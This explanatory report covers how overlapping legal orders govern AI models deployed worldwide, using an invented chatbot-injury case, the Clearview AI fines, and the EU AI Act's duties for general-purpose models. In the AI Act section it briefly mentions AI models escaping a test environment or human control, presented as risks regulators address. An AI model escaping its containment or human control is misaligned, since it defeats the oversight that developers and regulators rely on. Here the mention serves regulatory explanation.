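# How overlapping legal orders govern AI models deployed worldwide

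## Legal orders, jurisdiction and what can be varied in a global model

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now offer the same model to people in almost every country. A company may train a model in California, run copies of it in data centres in Ireland and Singapore, and answer questions that people type in Lagos or Lyon. Lawmakers, courts and regulators in several of those places may claim power over the company at once, under rules that differ or conflict. Courts faced the same problem earlier with ships, banks and search engines, and most of the vocabulary comes from those disputes. In practice, only some of these claims change what a developer does, because an authority may have the right to make a rule but no means of making a distant company obey it.

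Most of the disputes concern general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into many products. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, uses this term. The developer, which the Act calls the "provider", trains the model and makes it available. A deployer, such as a bank with a chatbot on its website, uses the model in a product or service.

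A hypothetical case helps distinguish the terms. Suppose a company is registered and headquartered in California, keeps most of its money there, and runs a chatbot on its own model. It also has a small branch office in Dublin, with a bank account for European subscriptions. The chatbot gives two users the same wrong advice about the dose of a heart medicine, and both end up in hospital. One is a citizen of a tribal nation who lives on its reservation in Arizona, and the other is a French citizen in Lyon.

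At least seven authorities could claim jurisdiction: the tribal nation, Arizona, California, the US federal government, France, Ireland and the European Union (EU). California and the federal government are home authorities, since the developer has its headquarters, staff and main assets in their territory. The tribal nation, Arizona, France and the EU are host authorities. People use the model and suffer its effects there, but the developer may own little or nothing there that a court could seize. Ireland has features of both, since the developer has a few staff there and one bank account that a court could seize.

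### Legal orders and legal pluralism

A legal order is a body of rules with its own institutions for making, applying and enforcing them. Arizona, France, the EU and a tribal nation with a council and a court each have one. Legal pluralism means that more than one legal order applies to the same people or conduct. The term also refers to the field that studies this.

Krisch (2021), in *Framing Entangled Legalities beyond the State*, distinguishes norms that people accept as parts of one common order from "entangled" norms, which bear on the same situation without a ranking settled in advance. Many federal countries have a common order because federal law overrides state law. If Congress and Arizona gave the Californian company contradictory instructions, a US court could declare Arizona's law displaced, which American lawyers call preemption, but no court has authority over both Arizona and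 France. In Krisch's account, EU and national law have been deeply entangled since the 1960s, and national constitutional courts have had a long conflict with the European Court of Justice.

Scholars have never agreed on what counts as law. John Griffiths, legal pluralism's leading champion for two decades, argued in 1986 that law is the self-regulation of any partly autonomous social group. On that definition, a developer's terms of service and the rules of a sports club are both law. The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry asked in 1988 where we would then stop speaking of law and find ourselves "simply describing social life". Griffiths came to accept the objection and in 2006 proposed dropping the word "law" from the theory. Tamanaha (2021) recounts this history in *A Reconstruction of Transnational Legal Pluralism and Law's Foundations* and defines law more simply as whatever people conventionally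 recognise as law. That includes the legal systems of France and Massachusetts but not Harvard's internal rules.

Ralf Michaels makes a rival proposal that matters more for the user on the reservation. He holds that a body of rules is law in relation to another legal order only if that other order recognises it. Tamanaha replies that this lets outsiders decide whether a working legal system counts as law. He gives the example of the British in Australia, who declared the land to have no law and then took it from communities that had lived there for aeons. Tamanaha seems right about what law is, since a tribal code does not stop being law when a court elsewhere declines to honour it. But recognition still has a practical effect on claimants, who can collect money on a judgment only at home if no other legal order recognises it.

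Company rules fall outside Tamanaha's definition, but they often put law into effect. Google, for example, decides requests under the EU's "right to be forgotten", which lets people ask a search engine to drop links about them. Tamanaha reports more than 845,000 requests, with 45% of the links removed. Most of those people never received a decision from anyone but Google.

### Making a rule, trying a case, compelling obedience

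Jurisdiction is a legal order's power over a person, thing or event. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) sets out the usual division into three powers. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make law that applies to someone. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to apply law to that person, mainly through courts and tribunals. Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to compel compliance, for instance by seizing money or closing an office. These definitions come from the *Restatement (Fourth)* of 2018, a summary of American foreign relations law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors.

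Keeping them apart matters because different limits apply to each. A country can often make rules about conduct abroad, but its officers must normally stop at the border. *Jurisdictional, Preliminary, and Procedural Concerns* (2014), a chapter of the American Society of International Law's handbook for judges, explains that the United States may enforce a foreign judgment against assets on its soil even where its own courts could not have heard the original case. But it may not seize property abroad to satisfy an American judgment, however sound. In the invented case, the EU can write a rule for the Californian company and a court in Lyon can perhaps try it, but a French bailiff cannot enforce the judgment at its head office. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes recognized the same limit in 1911, when he wrote that a state may punish someone who causes harm inside it from outside "if the state should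 succeed in getting him within its power".

An authority needs a legal basis to make rules for a developer. The oldest basis is territory, which gives California power over training that happens in California. Nationality lets a country regulate its own people and companies wherever they act. International law accepts either the place of incorporation or the main place of business as the test of a company's nationality.

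The effects ground matters most to host authorities. The American Law Institute's 1987 *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States* covered conduct abroad that "has or is intended to have substantial effect" in the regulating country. The 2018 wording, which H2O's *Territorial Principle* reproduces, depends only on whether the conduct has such an effect. Under either wording, the ground can apply even if a developer did not intend harm in Lyon. The victim's nationality is another ground, but a weak one here because the American examples in the judges' handbook mostly concern terrorism and attacks on officials.

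European law adds two grounds for jurisdiction that fit companies selling services online. One is a local establishment, such as the Dublin branch. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, covers personal data handled in the context of an EU establishment's activities, wherever the computers are. The other is placing a product on the market. The AI Act applies to a provider that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, even if it has no presence there. Both grounds can be seen as forms of territorial jurisdiction, based on the location of the office or the sale instead of the conduct.

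Ryngaert notes that the 2018 *Restatement* bases all the traditional grounds for jurisdiction on a broader test, a "genuine connection" between the country and what it regulates, but gives too little guidance on how strong that connection must be. Ryngaert's example is a foreign payment that merely clears through a bank account in the United States. The same question could arise for a chatbot answer that passes through a data centre in one country on its way to another.

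### Comity

With so many grounds available, two or more authorities can usually claim jurisdiction over the same conduct lawfully. Comity, the restraint or recognition that one authority offers another out of respect and without an international duty to do so, reduces the conflict somewhat. Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on International Comity* sorts the American doctrines by whose interests they respect. Courts respect foreign lawmakers when they apply foreign law or read an unclear statute as applying only within the country's borders. They respect foreign courts when they enforce a foreign judgment or hold back from a case already before a foreign court.

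Developers can expect little protection from the principle of reasonableness. The 1987 *Restatement* said that international law forbids a country to regulate unreasonably where other countries also have a stake. The 2018 version keeps reasonableness only as a guide to reading American statutes, and says that interfering with another nation's authority can be reasonable if it advances a legitimate American interest. Ryngaert agrees that state practice never supported the older claim, but argues that general principles such as non-intervention and proportionality still require courts to weigh everyone's interests.

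Courts have mostly declined to limit their own country's or bloc's laws out of comity. In *Hartford Fire* (1993), the US Supreme Court applied American competition law to London reinsurers that British law already regulated. It saw no conflict that required restraint, because the companies could obey both countries' laws. In 1988, the European Court of Justice had declined to let comity limit European competition rules in a case about foreign wood pulp producers. If courts reason about AI as the Supreme Court did in *Hartford Fire*, a developer that can satisfy two regimes by following the stricter one will have no comity argument.

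### Which court, which law, and who will enforce the result

Conflict of laws is the set of rules courts use for private disputes linked to more than one legal order. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Using TLB to Teach Conflict of Laws (2026 Update)* (2026) divides the subject, as most law schools do, into personal jurisdiction, choice of law and the enforcement of judgments. These determine which court can hear a claimant's case, which law that court will apply, and whether courts elsewhere will give effect to the result.

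To decide whether a court can hear a case, American judges use a test dating from 1945, which asks whether the defendant has enough "minimum contacts" with the place for a trial there to be fair. If a claim is unrelated to the defendant's local activity, a court may hear it only where the defendant is "essentially at home", as the Supreme Court put it in 2014. The invented company is at home in California, while an Arizona court would have to base its jurisdiction on the company's dealings with Arizonans. Under EU rules, a person in Lyon can generally sue at home over a consumer contract if the trader directed its business to France.

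The court that hears a case does not always apply its own law. A Californian judge might decide the Lyon user's claim under French law, because the injury happened in France. Regulators have no such choice, since they apply the law that created them.

Developers try to settle both matters in advance in their terms of service. A forum-selection clause names the court that will resolve disputes under the contract. A choice-of-law clause, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Choice-of-Law Clauses* defines it, names the law that governs the contract and sometimes related claims. According to the blog's *A Primer on Forum Selection Clauses*, American courts read a forum-selection clause as allowing suits elsewhere unless it contains a word such as "must", "only" or "exclusive". American courts have presumed forum-selection clauses enforceable since the 1970s, but they set one aside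 if it is unreasonable or offends a strong public policy of the place where the claimant sued. They may also refuse to enforce a clause that would send the case to a court that would ignore a right the customer cannot legally give up.

Roosevelt, in *The State Whose Law is Selected*, finds a similar pattern for choice of law: the parties' freedom to choose is almost universally accepted, but it is limited where one side has much more power than the other. Neither clause binds a regulator, because the regulator is not a party to the contract.

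The table runs the three questions for each authority in the invented case.

| Authority and its ground | Which court or regulator | Which law | Who must enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tribal nation: harm to its citizen on its land | Tribal court, within the limits that federal law sets on tribal power over outsiders | Tribal code and custom, with any outside law the tribe has adopted | Californian courts, for money held there |
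| Arizona: harm inside the state | State court, if the company has enough contacts with Arizona | Arizona's own rules choose, perhaps between tribal, Arizonan and Californian law | Californian courts, which the US Constitution obliges to honour other states' judgments |
| California: the company's home and place of training | State court, open to both users | California's rules choose, and may point to Arizonan, tribal or French law | Its own officers |
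| US federal government: territory and nationality | Federal regulators, and federal courts for many suits between people of different states or countries | Federal statutes where they apply, otherwise the law that state rules select | Federal officers, anywhere in the country |
| France: harm to its citizen in Lyon | French courts and regulators | French law in most injury cases | French officers, other EU courts, and Californian courts for the rest |
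| Ireland: the Dublin branch | Irish courts and regulators | Irish and EU law for the branch's conduct, probably French law for the injury | Irish officers, who can reach the Dublin account |
| EU: the model is on its market | European Commission for the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, national courts for the user's claim | EU law | Officers of member states inside the EU, and foreign courts only if they agree |

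Most of the last column points to California or Dublin, because the money is there. How American courts treat French judgments therefore matters to the Lyon user. Letters Blogatory's *The United States Signs the Judgments Convention* (2022) describes American courts as quite liberal in enforcing foreign orders to pay money, and complains that foreign courts are often less generous in return.

The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention would set common rules for recognising foreign judgments. It has been in force for the EU since 1 September 2023, according to the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, in its entry *Convention on the recognition and enforcement of foreign judgments*. The United States signed it in March 2022, but it is unclear whether ratification will follow, according to Legal 500, a guide for practising lawyers. The treaty covers only civil and commercial judgments,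 so a regulator's fine would fall outside it. An older Hague treaty supports forum-selection clauses across borders. The United States signed that one in January 2009 but had not ratified it as of 2024, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Recent Developments Concerning the Hague Judgments Convention and COCA*.

### How a model reaches its users

How much a host authority can achieve also depends on how people get access to the model. In the simplest arrangement, they use the developer's own app or website, and the developer runs the model, holds the accounts, sees roughly where each user is, and can cut anyone off. Another company may instead connect its own product to the model through an application programming interface (API), which passes each request to the developer's servers and returns the answer. The developer then knows its business customer but may know little about that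 customer's users. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google also resell access to other developers' models from their own data centres, which puts another firm between the developer and the user.

An open-weight model is distributed as a file containing its weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who downloads the file can run the model on their own machines, and the developer cannot switch those copies off.

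*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with older AI systems, which a developer typically built for one known purpose, often together with the customer, on infrastructure in a single jurisdiction. A general-purpose model can easily cross borders, and its developer cannot foresee most of its uses. Having more companies in the chain makes blame harder to assign, but it can also make enforcement easier. If the Lyon user had taken the bad advice from a French pharmacy's app that ran on the Californian model, France could have acted against a deployer with premises, staff and a bank account in France. Wang and colleagues point out that under the AI Act a deployer that substantially modifies a system, or changes its purpose, takes on a provider's duties.

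### What a developer can change from place to place

When the model runs on servers under the developer's control, the developer can vary much of the service around it by country. It can refuse access from some places, using the internet address, phone number or payment card to guess where a user is. It can add filters that check questions and answers, and hidden instructions that tell the model how to behave for a given market. It can also set different terms of service, or switch off voice, image generation or memory.

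OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes one global model with local versions, including a pilot of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum. Under this policy, localisation may alter language and tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". Where a law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, the company promises to tell the user what type of information is missing and why. Certain prohibitions, such as the one on helping with mass surveillance, apply everywhere. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, bars localisation from overriding its more binding principles "except as it relates to legal compliance". That exception leaves room for a government to change what its residents see. These are the company's own promises, and they do not establish how it responds when a government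 presses hard.

Location data also limits how finely a developer can vary its service by place. An IP address usually identifies a user's country correctly, but it is much less reliable within a state, and a reservation boundary may run through the middle of a town. A developer can therefore build a rule for France into a chatbot more easily than a rule for one tribal nation, whatever the legal merits of each. Users can also disguise their location with a virtual private network.

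Other parts of a model are harder to vary by country. Every copy carries the effects of the same training data, and deleting a document from the company's files afterwards does not remove its influence from the weights. A developer could train a separate model for each country, but few would do so willingly, because large general-purpose models need, by Wang and colleagues' figures, about 100 times as much computing on average as earlier systems. Further training on a small set of local examples, known as fine-tuning, takes far less computing, but it does not change how the original model was trained. Wang and colleagues ask how EU regulators should treat a local firm that fine-tunes a model whose developer probably broke the GDPR by training it on Europeans' personal data.

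Testing before release is hard to divide by country for a similar reason. If a test finds that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the finding holds for those weights wherever they run. The developer can test a French filter separately or share its results with only some governments, but it cannot confine the danger to one market.

The difference affects whether a rule changes the product outside the jurisdiction that made it. A developer can comply with a rule about filters or features in one country without changing the product elsewhere. If the rule is about training data or weights, the developer has to change the model for everyone, build a second one, stay out of that market, or sell there anyway and risk the penalty. If it changes the model for everyone, one authority's law shapes the product in places where that authority has no power. This is called regulatory spillover,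 or the Brussels effect when the law comes from the EU.

If France, after the injury in Lyon, required a warning under every answer about medicine, the company could add it for French users without changing what users in Arizona see. If France instead required the company to remove unreliable medical pages from the training data, the company would have to train a new model, and the user on the reservation would probably get the new model too.

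## Clearview AI: foreign fines that are hard to collect

Clearview AI sells a search engine for faces. Its software copies photographs from public websites, turns each face into a list of numbers, and stores the results in a database that police can search with a picture of an unknown person. Although this tool is narrower than a general-purpose model, the company's legal position is close to the one the invented Californian developer would be in if it had no Dublin branch. Clearview is a Delaware corporation headquartered in New York, and it had no corporate presence in the UK when the British regulator acted against it in 2022. Authorities in five European countries have fined it roughly €105 million in total, and it appears to have paid none of that.

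### The British case

In May 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, fined Clearview £7,552,800 and issued an enforcement notice. According to Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026), the notice required the company to stop obtaining and using UK residents' data and to delete what it already had. The ICO relied on the GDPR for conduct up to the end of 2020, and after that on the near-identical version the UK kept when it left the EU.

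Clearview gave a small number of UK clients a trial between June 2019 and March 2020, and they ran 721 searches, according to the Upper Tribunal's *ICO v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the main judgment in the case. By the time of the fine, all its clients were outside the UK, in countries including the United States, Panama, Brazil, Mexico and the Dominican Republic.

Clearview appealed, arguing that the ICO had no jurisdiction. The First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against regulators, agreed in October 2023 because Clearview served foreign police and security agencies. Slaughter and May's *Clearview AI*, a law firm's note on that ruling, mentions reports that the ICO was unsure whether an appeal would be a good use of its resources. The ICO did appeal, and the Upper Tribunal reversed the ruling in October 2025. More than three years after the fine, it sent the case back to the First-tier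 Tribunal to decide whether Clearview had broken the rules, which no British tribunal had yet decided.

Clearview obtained permission to appeal again, according to a 19 December 2025 update to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Court of Appeal began a three-day hearing on 19 October 2026 (Rijo, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, 2026) and had not ruled by late October.

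### How the GDPR applies to a company with no local office

Under Article 3(2), the GDPR applies to a company without an establishment in the EU if its use of personal data is related to offering goods or services to people in the EU, or to monitoring what they do there. The UK GDPR has the same structure. Clearview offered nothing to the British public, so the ICO relied on the monitoring provision, Article 3(2)(b).

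The First-tier Tribunal broke that provision into four conditions. The company must process personal data, which Clearview did whenever it copied and stored a photograph. The data must concern people in the UK, and the tribunal found that a database of billions of images included some. The company must have no establishment in the UK, which nobody disputed. The processing must relate to monitoring those people's behaviour in the UK.

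Most of the argument was about this last condition, because the GDPR defines neither "monitoring" nor "behaviour". The First-tier Tribunal reasoned that a description of behaviour needs a verb. Where someone is, whom they associate with and what they are carrying all count as behaviour, but their height or hair colour does not. It held that police who use Clearview's results to work out such behaviour are monitoring people, even if they run only one search. The tribunal rejected the ICO's further argument that Clearview itself monitored people, because turning faces into numbers and grouping similar ones is a mathematical exercise that reveals nothing about what anyone did.

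The Upper Tribunal disagreed about Clearview's own role. In its view, automatic collection and sorting can be monitoring if the purpose includes possible later use to profile a person. The ICO's barrister gave the example of a hotel that leaves a security camera running in its lobby, and the judges agreed that the hotel is monitoring its guests even if nobody watches the recording. Clearview had objected that it sorted its data by face, not by behaviour. The judges thought this counted against Clearview, because anyone who wants to follow a person's behaviour will want the records filed under that person.

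The Upper Tribunal also read "related to" broadly, so the GDPR can apply to a company whose data processing supports monitoring by someone else. Otherwise, as the First-tier Tribunal had pointed out, a company could escape the GDPR by handing the monitoring to a separate firm. Clearview's barrister conceded that the company would be in "grave difficulty" on an ordinary reading of the words, but argued on grounds of comity that judges should give a law with effects abroad the narrowest meaning its language allows. The Upper Tribunal rejected this argument because legislators had expressly written Article 3(2) to apply abroad.

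A developer that scrapes the web to train a language model may collect much of the same material, but it does not normally organize it by person. The judges gave considerable weight to the fact that Clearview did. This difference may not matter much for the largest developers, because they sell subscriptions to people in Europe and are therefore covered anyway on the ground of offering goods or services.

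### Why serving foreign police gave no exemption

The GDPR excludes activities "outside the scope of Union law", and the First-tier Tribunal had applied this exclusion to Clearview because of its clients' work. The Upper Tribunal limited the exclusion to activities that EU member states have kept under their own control, such as national security. Clearview, a private company in New York, therefore could not rely on it merely because police forces in other countries bought its service.

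Clearview also argued that when a police officer uploads a picture, the company's processing and the officer's are "two sides of the same coin", so regulating the company means indirectly regulating a foreign state. The judges saw two separate, successive tasks. Clearview scrapes, measures and files the photographs long before any officer uploads anything, and the officer plays no part in searching the database.

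State immunity did not help Clearview either. It protects states, and sometimes companies that act as their agents or exercise their sovereign authority, but Clearview did not claim to be an agent. When arguing about monitoring, it had stressed its independence from its clients to distance itself from their use of the results, which was hard to reconcile with claiming immunity. The judges found no authority for giving immunity to an independent commercial supplier.

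These questions are all before the Court of Appeal. According to Rijo, Privacy International, a charity supporting the ICO in the case, argues that the appeal must fail if the court finds that Clearview itself monitors people. A win for Clearview on the foreign-client point could help other AI companies that sell to governments abroad.

### The other European fines

Privacy groups in Europe were challenging Clearview by May 2021 (Euronews, *European privacy groups challenge facial scan firm Clearview*, 2021). Regulators in four EU countries later fined the company. Austria's regulator also found Clearview's processing unlawful in 2023 but imposed no fine.

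| Country | Announced | Amount | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million | None reported |
| UK | May 2022 | £7.55 million (about €9 million) | Appeal pending |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | None reported |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million | None reported |
| France, for not complying with the 2022 order | May 2023 | €5.2 million | None reported |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million, with up to €5.1 million more for continued breaches | None reported |

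The EU fines total €95.7 million, excluding the possible additional Dutch penalty. In October 2025 noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, said EU regulators had found no way to enforce their fines and bans against Clearview.

Clearview might have struggled to pay the fines even if it had been willing. In American litigation over the same database, a retired federal judge who acted as mediator attested that the company could not pay a judgment "in the tens, never mind the hundreds, of millions of dollars". The statement appears in Judge Hamilton's 2026 federal appeals court opinion in *In re Clearview AI*.

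### Why American courts will not collect them

Anyone trying to collect from Clearview would probably have to go to court in New York. American courts usually enforce foreign money judgments, but they make an exception for penalties. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1825 that the courts of one country do not carry out the penal laws of another. In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the Supreme Court said that whether a law is penal depends on whether its purpose is to punish an offence against the public or to give a remedy to the person who was wronged.

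A GDPR fine punishes a breach, and the money goes to the state rather than to the people in the photographs. New York's statute on foreign money judgments expressly excludes fines and other penalties. Collection is also difficult because a regulator's fine begins as an administrative decision, not a court judgment.

The rule has a reasonable basis. A court that collects a foreign fine uses its officers to enforce another government's policy, and it would have to choose which governments to help. A New York judge who collected a French privacy fine would need a principle for refusing to collect a Russian fine for criticising the army. Courts prefer to leave such choices to governments, which can agree by treaty to collect each other's penalties.

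If a resident of Lyon won damages from Clearview in a French court, an American court could treat the award, unlike a fine, as an ordinary money judgment. Clearview would probably argue that the French court had no jurisdiction over a company with no French office or customers. Few people would litigate that question over one photograph.

### What a regulator can do instead

Article 27 of the GDPR addresses part of the problem by requiring most companies that come under the law through Article 3(2) to appoint a representative in the EU, whom regulators and members of the public can contact. The EU AI Act has a similar requirement for foreign developers. But a company that rejects the whole law is unlikely to appoint anyone, and Italy's regulator had to order Clearview to do so in 2022. Even when a company has a representative, this does little to help collect money from it. The High Court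 in London held in 2021, in a case about another company, that claimants cannot sue a representative for breaches by the company it represents.

Regulators can more easily enforce fines against Clearview's local customers. In February 2021 Sweden's regulator fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, for using Clearview unlawfully. When the Dutch regulator announced its fine against Clearview in 2024, it warned that Dutch organisations could expect heavy fines if they used the service.

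Regulators can also target a company's managers. The Dutch authority said in 2024 that it would look into holding Clearview's directors personally liable. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. If prosecutors take it up, travel to Europe could become risky for the managers. Neither step is known to have led to a penalty.

The regulator's remaining option is to ask its own courts to seize assets, such as a bank account or money that a local customer owes Clearview, if it can find any. Clearview stores its copied photographs with a cloud provider, which might respond to pressure if it does business in Europe. But the case would be difficult if the servers and the contract are both American.

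### What Illinois obtained

In the same month as the British fine, Clearview accepted restrictions from a court in Illinois. Clearview is based in New York, whose courts must honour an Illinois judgment because both states are in the US. Illinois also has an unusually strong law, the Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008. It lets people sue over the misuse of their fingerprints or face measurements and claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Facebook settled one BIPA case for $650 million.

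The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued under this law and settled in May 2022. According to Hamilton, the settlement permanently barred Clearview from giving private parties access to its database except in compliance with BIPA, and required it to let Illinois residents opt out. It also barred the company from serving Illinois state and local agencies, including the police, for five years. Since then, Clearview's only customers have been federal and state agencies and their contractors.

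Clearview changed its software as well. According to the Upper Tribunal, it blocked searches of photographs whose location data placed them in Illinois, and stopped measuring faces in images from Illinois internet addresses or from web pages with "Chicago" or "Illinois" in the address. These filters must miss many Illinois residents, because Clearview estimated that only about 2% of its images carried location data in January 2022. But they show that the company could vary its service by place when it had a reason to. Clearview once offered UK residents their own way to ask it to stop using their pictures, but it no longer did so by the time of the First-tier Tribunal's ruling.

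A second American settlement has fared worse. People across the country had brought class actions, in which a few claimants sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and a federal court in Illinois combined them. Since Clearview could not afford a large payment, the parties agreed in effect on a share of the company:

- If Clearview went public, merged or was sold, the class would receive the value of a 23% stake, which the court put at about $51.75 million on a January 2024 valuation.
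- A court-appointed settlement master could instead sell the stake, or demand 17% of the company's revenue since the settlement's final approval. The deadline for that demand was 30 September 2027.
- Each Illinois resident would get ten shares of the proceeds, each resident of California, New York or Virginia five, and everyone else one.

The deal placed no new limits on Clearview's business, and Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025) reports that a bipartisan group of states called it unfair for that reason. The district court approved the settlement in March 2025, but the appeals court set it aside on 13 July 2026 because nobody in the negotiations had represented only the people who would get one share. Hamilton did not object in principle to the stake or to the lack of restrictions. The case has gone back to the district court, so the ACLU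 settlement is the one that still binds Clearview.

Claimants in any new talks may also have less to bargain with. In April 2026 the same appeals court held that a 2024 amendment to BIPA applies to pending cases, as Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) explains. The amendment limits damages to one recovery per person instead of one per scan.

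American courts have restricted whom Clearview sells to, but they have not stopped it from collecting images of faces. Hamilton noted that the objectors had found no statute that Clearview's current practices clearly violate. When other states, such as California and Virginia, passed privacy laws that covered the company, it either extended its opt-out to them or stopped doing business there. The federal government has the most power over Clearview and is also one of its customers.

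### Whether an uncollected fine is pointless

There are good reasons to think that pursuing Clearview from abroad is not worth the expense. Its database held an estimated 20 billion images in October 2022, after most of the European decisions. Despite deletion orders from several countries, it had roughly tripled by March 2026, to more than 60 billion according to the law firm Ashfords. Litigation also costs a regulator money that it could spend on companies within its power. Australia's regulator ordered Clearview in 2021 to stop collecting Australians' faces and delete those it had, but decided in August 2024 that further action was not worthwhile. Canadian regulators issued similar orders, which Clearview has fought in court there.

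The usual reply is that a fine closes a market even if nobody collects it. Clearview does seem to have little or no European business, and a European police force would now have to explain why it was buying from a company that the force's own regulator had declared unlawful. In Britain, though, the trial ended in March 2020, more than two years before the fine, so the fine may have helped keep Clearview from returning but did not cause it to leave. The Swedish penalty is probably better evidence of deterrence, since it fell on a customer that had to pay.

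Clearview's behaviour suggests that it takes the British order seriously. It has argued the case before three levels of courts and tribunals and, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026), maintains that an order to delete data could end its business. That claim is partly advocacy, because Clearview wants the order overturned. Unpaid fines are also a practical concern because they remain due, and a buyer with offices in Europe might have to deal with them, which could lower the price that Clearview's owners get for the company.

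The threat of legal action against Clearview's managers is hard to assess until a prosecutor or regulator acts on it. The fines have so far probably helped keep Clearview from selling in Europe but done little for the Europeans whose faces are in its database. Clearview can do without European sales because its customers are elsewhere. A developer with millions of European subscribers would find the same fines much harder to ignore, since regulators could collect from its local offices and bank accounts.

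## The EU AI Act and its effects outside Europe

Unlike Clearview, developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have many European customers to lose. The AI Act's duties apply to developers that offer a model in the EU, wherever they are based, so these companies must accept the duties or give up those customers. Whether the Act also changes the models people use elsewhere depends on which duties a developer can confine to Europe.

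### How the Act applies to developers abroad

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* gives the Act's rule on scope as amended in 2026. It covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". Placing on the market means making the model available there for the first time, whether for payment or free. The Act's preamble counts access through an API and direct download as ways of doing so. The invented Californian company would therefore come under the Act once it let people in Lyon subscribe, even if it closed its Dublin branch.

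The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is the finished product built around a model, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Article 2 reaches further for systems than for models, because it also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if the system's output is used there. A New York firm that scores loan applicants for a bank in Milan would fall under this rule even if it never sold its software in Europe.

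The article also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and models developed and put into service only for scientific research. Research, testing and development before a model reaches the market are exempt too. This last exemption led to the doubts reported in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) about whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment.

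### What the provider of a model owes

PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* reports that, under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and it can generate language. That threshold is low enough to include many models well behind the frontier. Under the same guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than about a third of the computing used to train the original, and most firms that fine-tune a model use far less.

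The Act's duties for model providers began on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Providers must write technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request. They must also give companies that build on the model the information they need, publish a summary of the training content, and adopt a copyright policy. According to the preamble, that policy should respect EU law even if the model was trained abroad. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

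More duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that they could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the general threshold, and the provider must notify the Commission when a model reaches that level. The provider must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions the risks of cyberattacks, manipulation of people, violations of fundamental rights, models that escape human control, and disasters involving chemical, biological or nuclear materials.

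These duties mostly concern what the developer knows and writes down about a model. The Act does not set a maximum error rate for a chatbot's medical answers or require anyone's permission before a release. A developer that documented its model and dealt properly with any systemic risk could comply and still sell a model that gives the two users in the invented case bad advice.

### The authorised representative

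A provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU, by written mandate, before placing a model on the market there (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*). The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on models, can ask to see the mandate. Friedl (2025) points out that EU law already uses such representatives for privacy, online platforms, cybersecurity and medical devices.

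The representative checks that the documentation exists, keeps a copy and answers the authorities. Under *Article 54*, the mandate must allow the AI Office to address the representative "in addition to or instead of the provider". If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why.

The AI Act's requirement to appoint a representative goes further than the GDPR's, which did nothing to make Clearview pay its fines. If a developer's representative resigns, the developer must appoint another before it can lawfully release its next model in the EU, and the AI Office will already know why the last one resigned. However, the representative only acts as a contact and reports problems to the AI Office. It does not have to pay the developer's fines if the developer fails to.

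### The Code of Practice

The Act's duties are short and general. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns them into detailed commitments. Independent experts drafted it for the Commission, and its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. All providers can use the first two, and the third is for models with systemic risk. Under the safety chapter, a developer writes a framework that sets out which risks it tests for, what level of risk it will accept, and what it will do when a model approaches that level. The developer also sends the AI Office a report on each model.

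Signing the code is voluntary. Under Article 55, a provider of a systemic-risk model may rely on the code to show that it complies, until an official European standard replaces it. A provider that does not sign must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

When the Commission published its first list of signatories on 1 August 2025, more than two dozen companies had signed the whole code. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and complained that the copyright provisions went too far. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No large Chinese developer was on the list. Meta and xAI must still meet all the Act's requirements, but they have to find their own way to prove compliance.

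### What the AI Office can do

The duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them, starting on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Office can now request documents and information from model providers, get access to a model to evaluate it, require the provider to correct a problem, and impose fines. It can use independent experts for the evaluations, according to the preamble as reproduced by SpringLex (2024).

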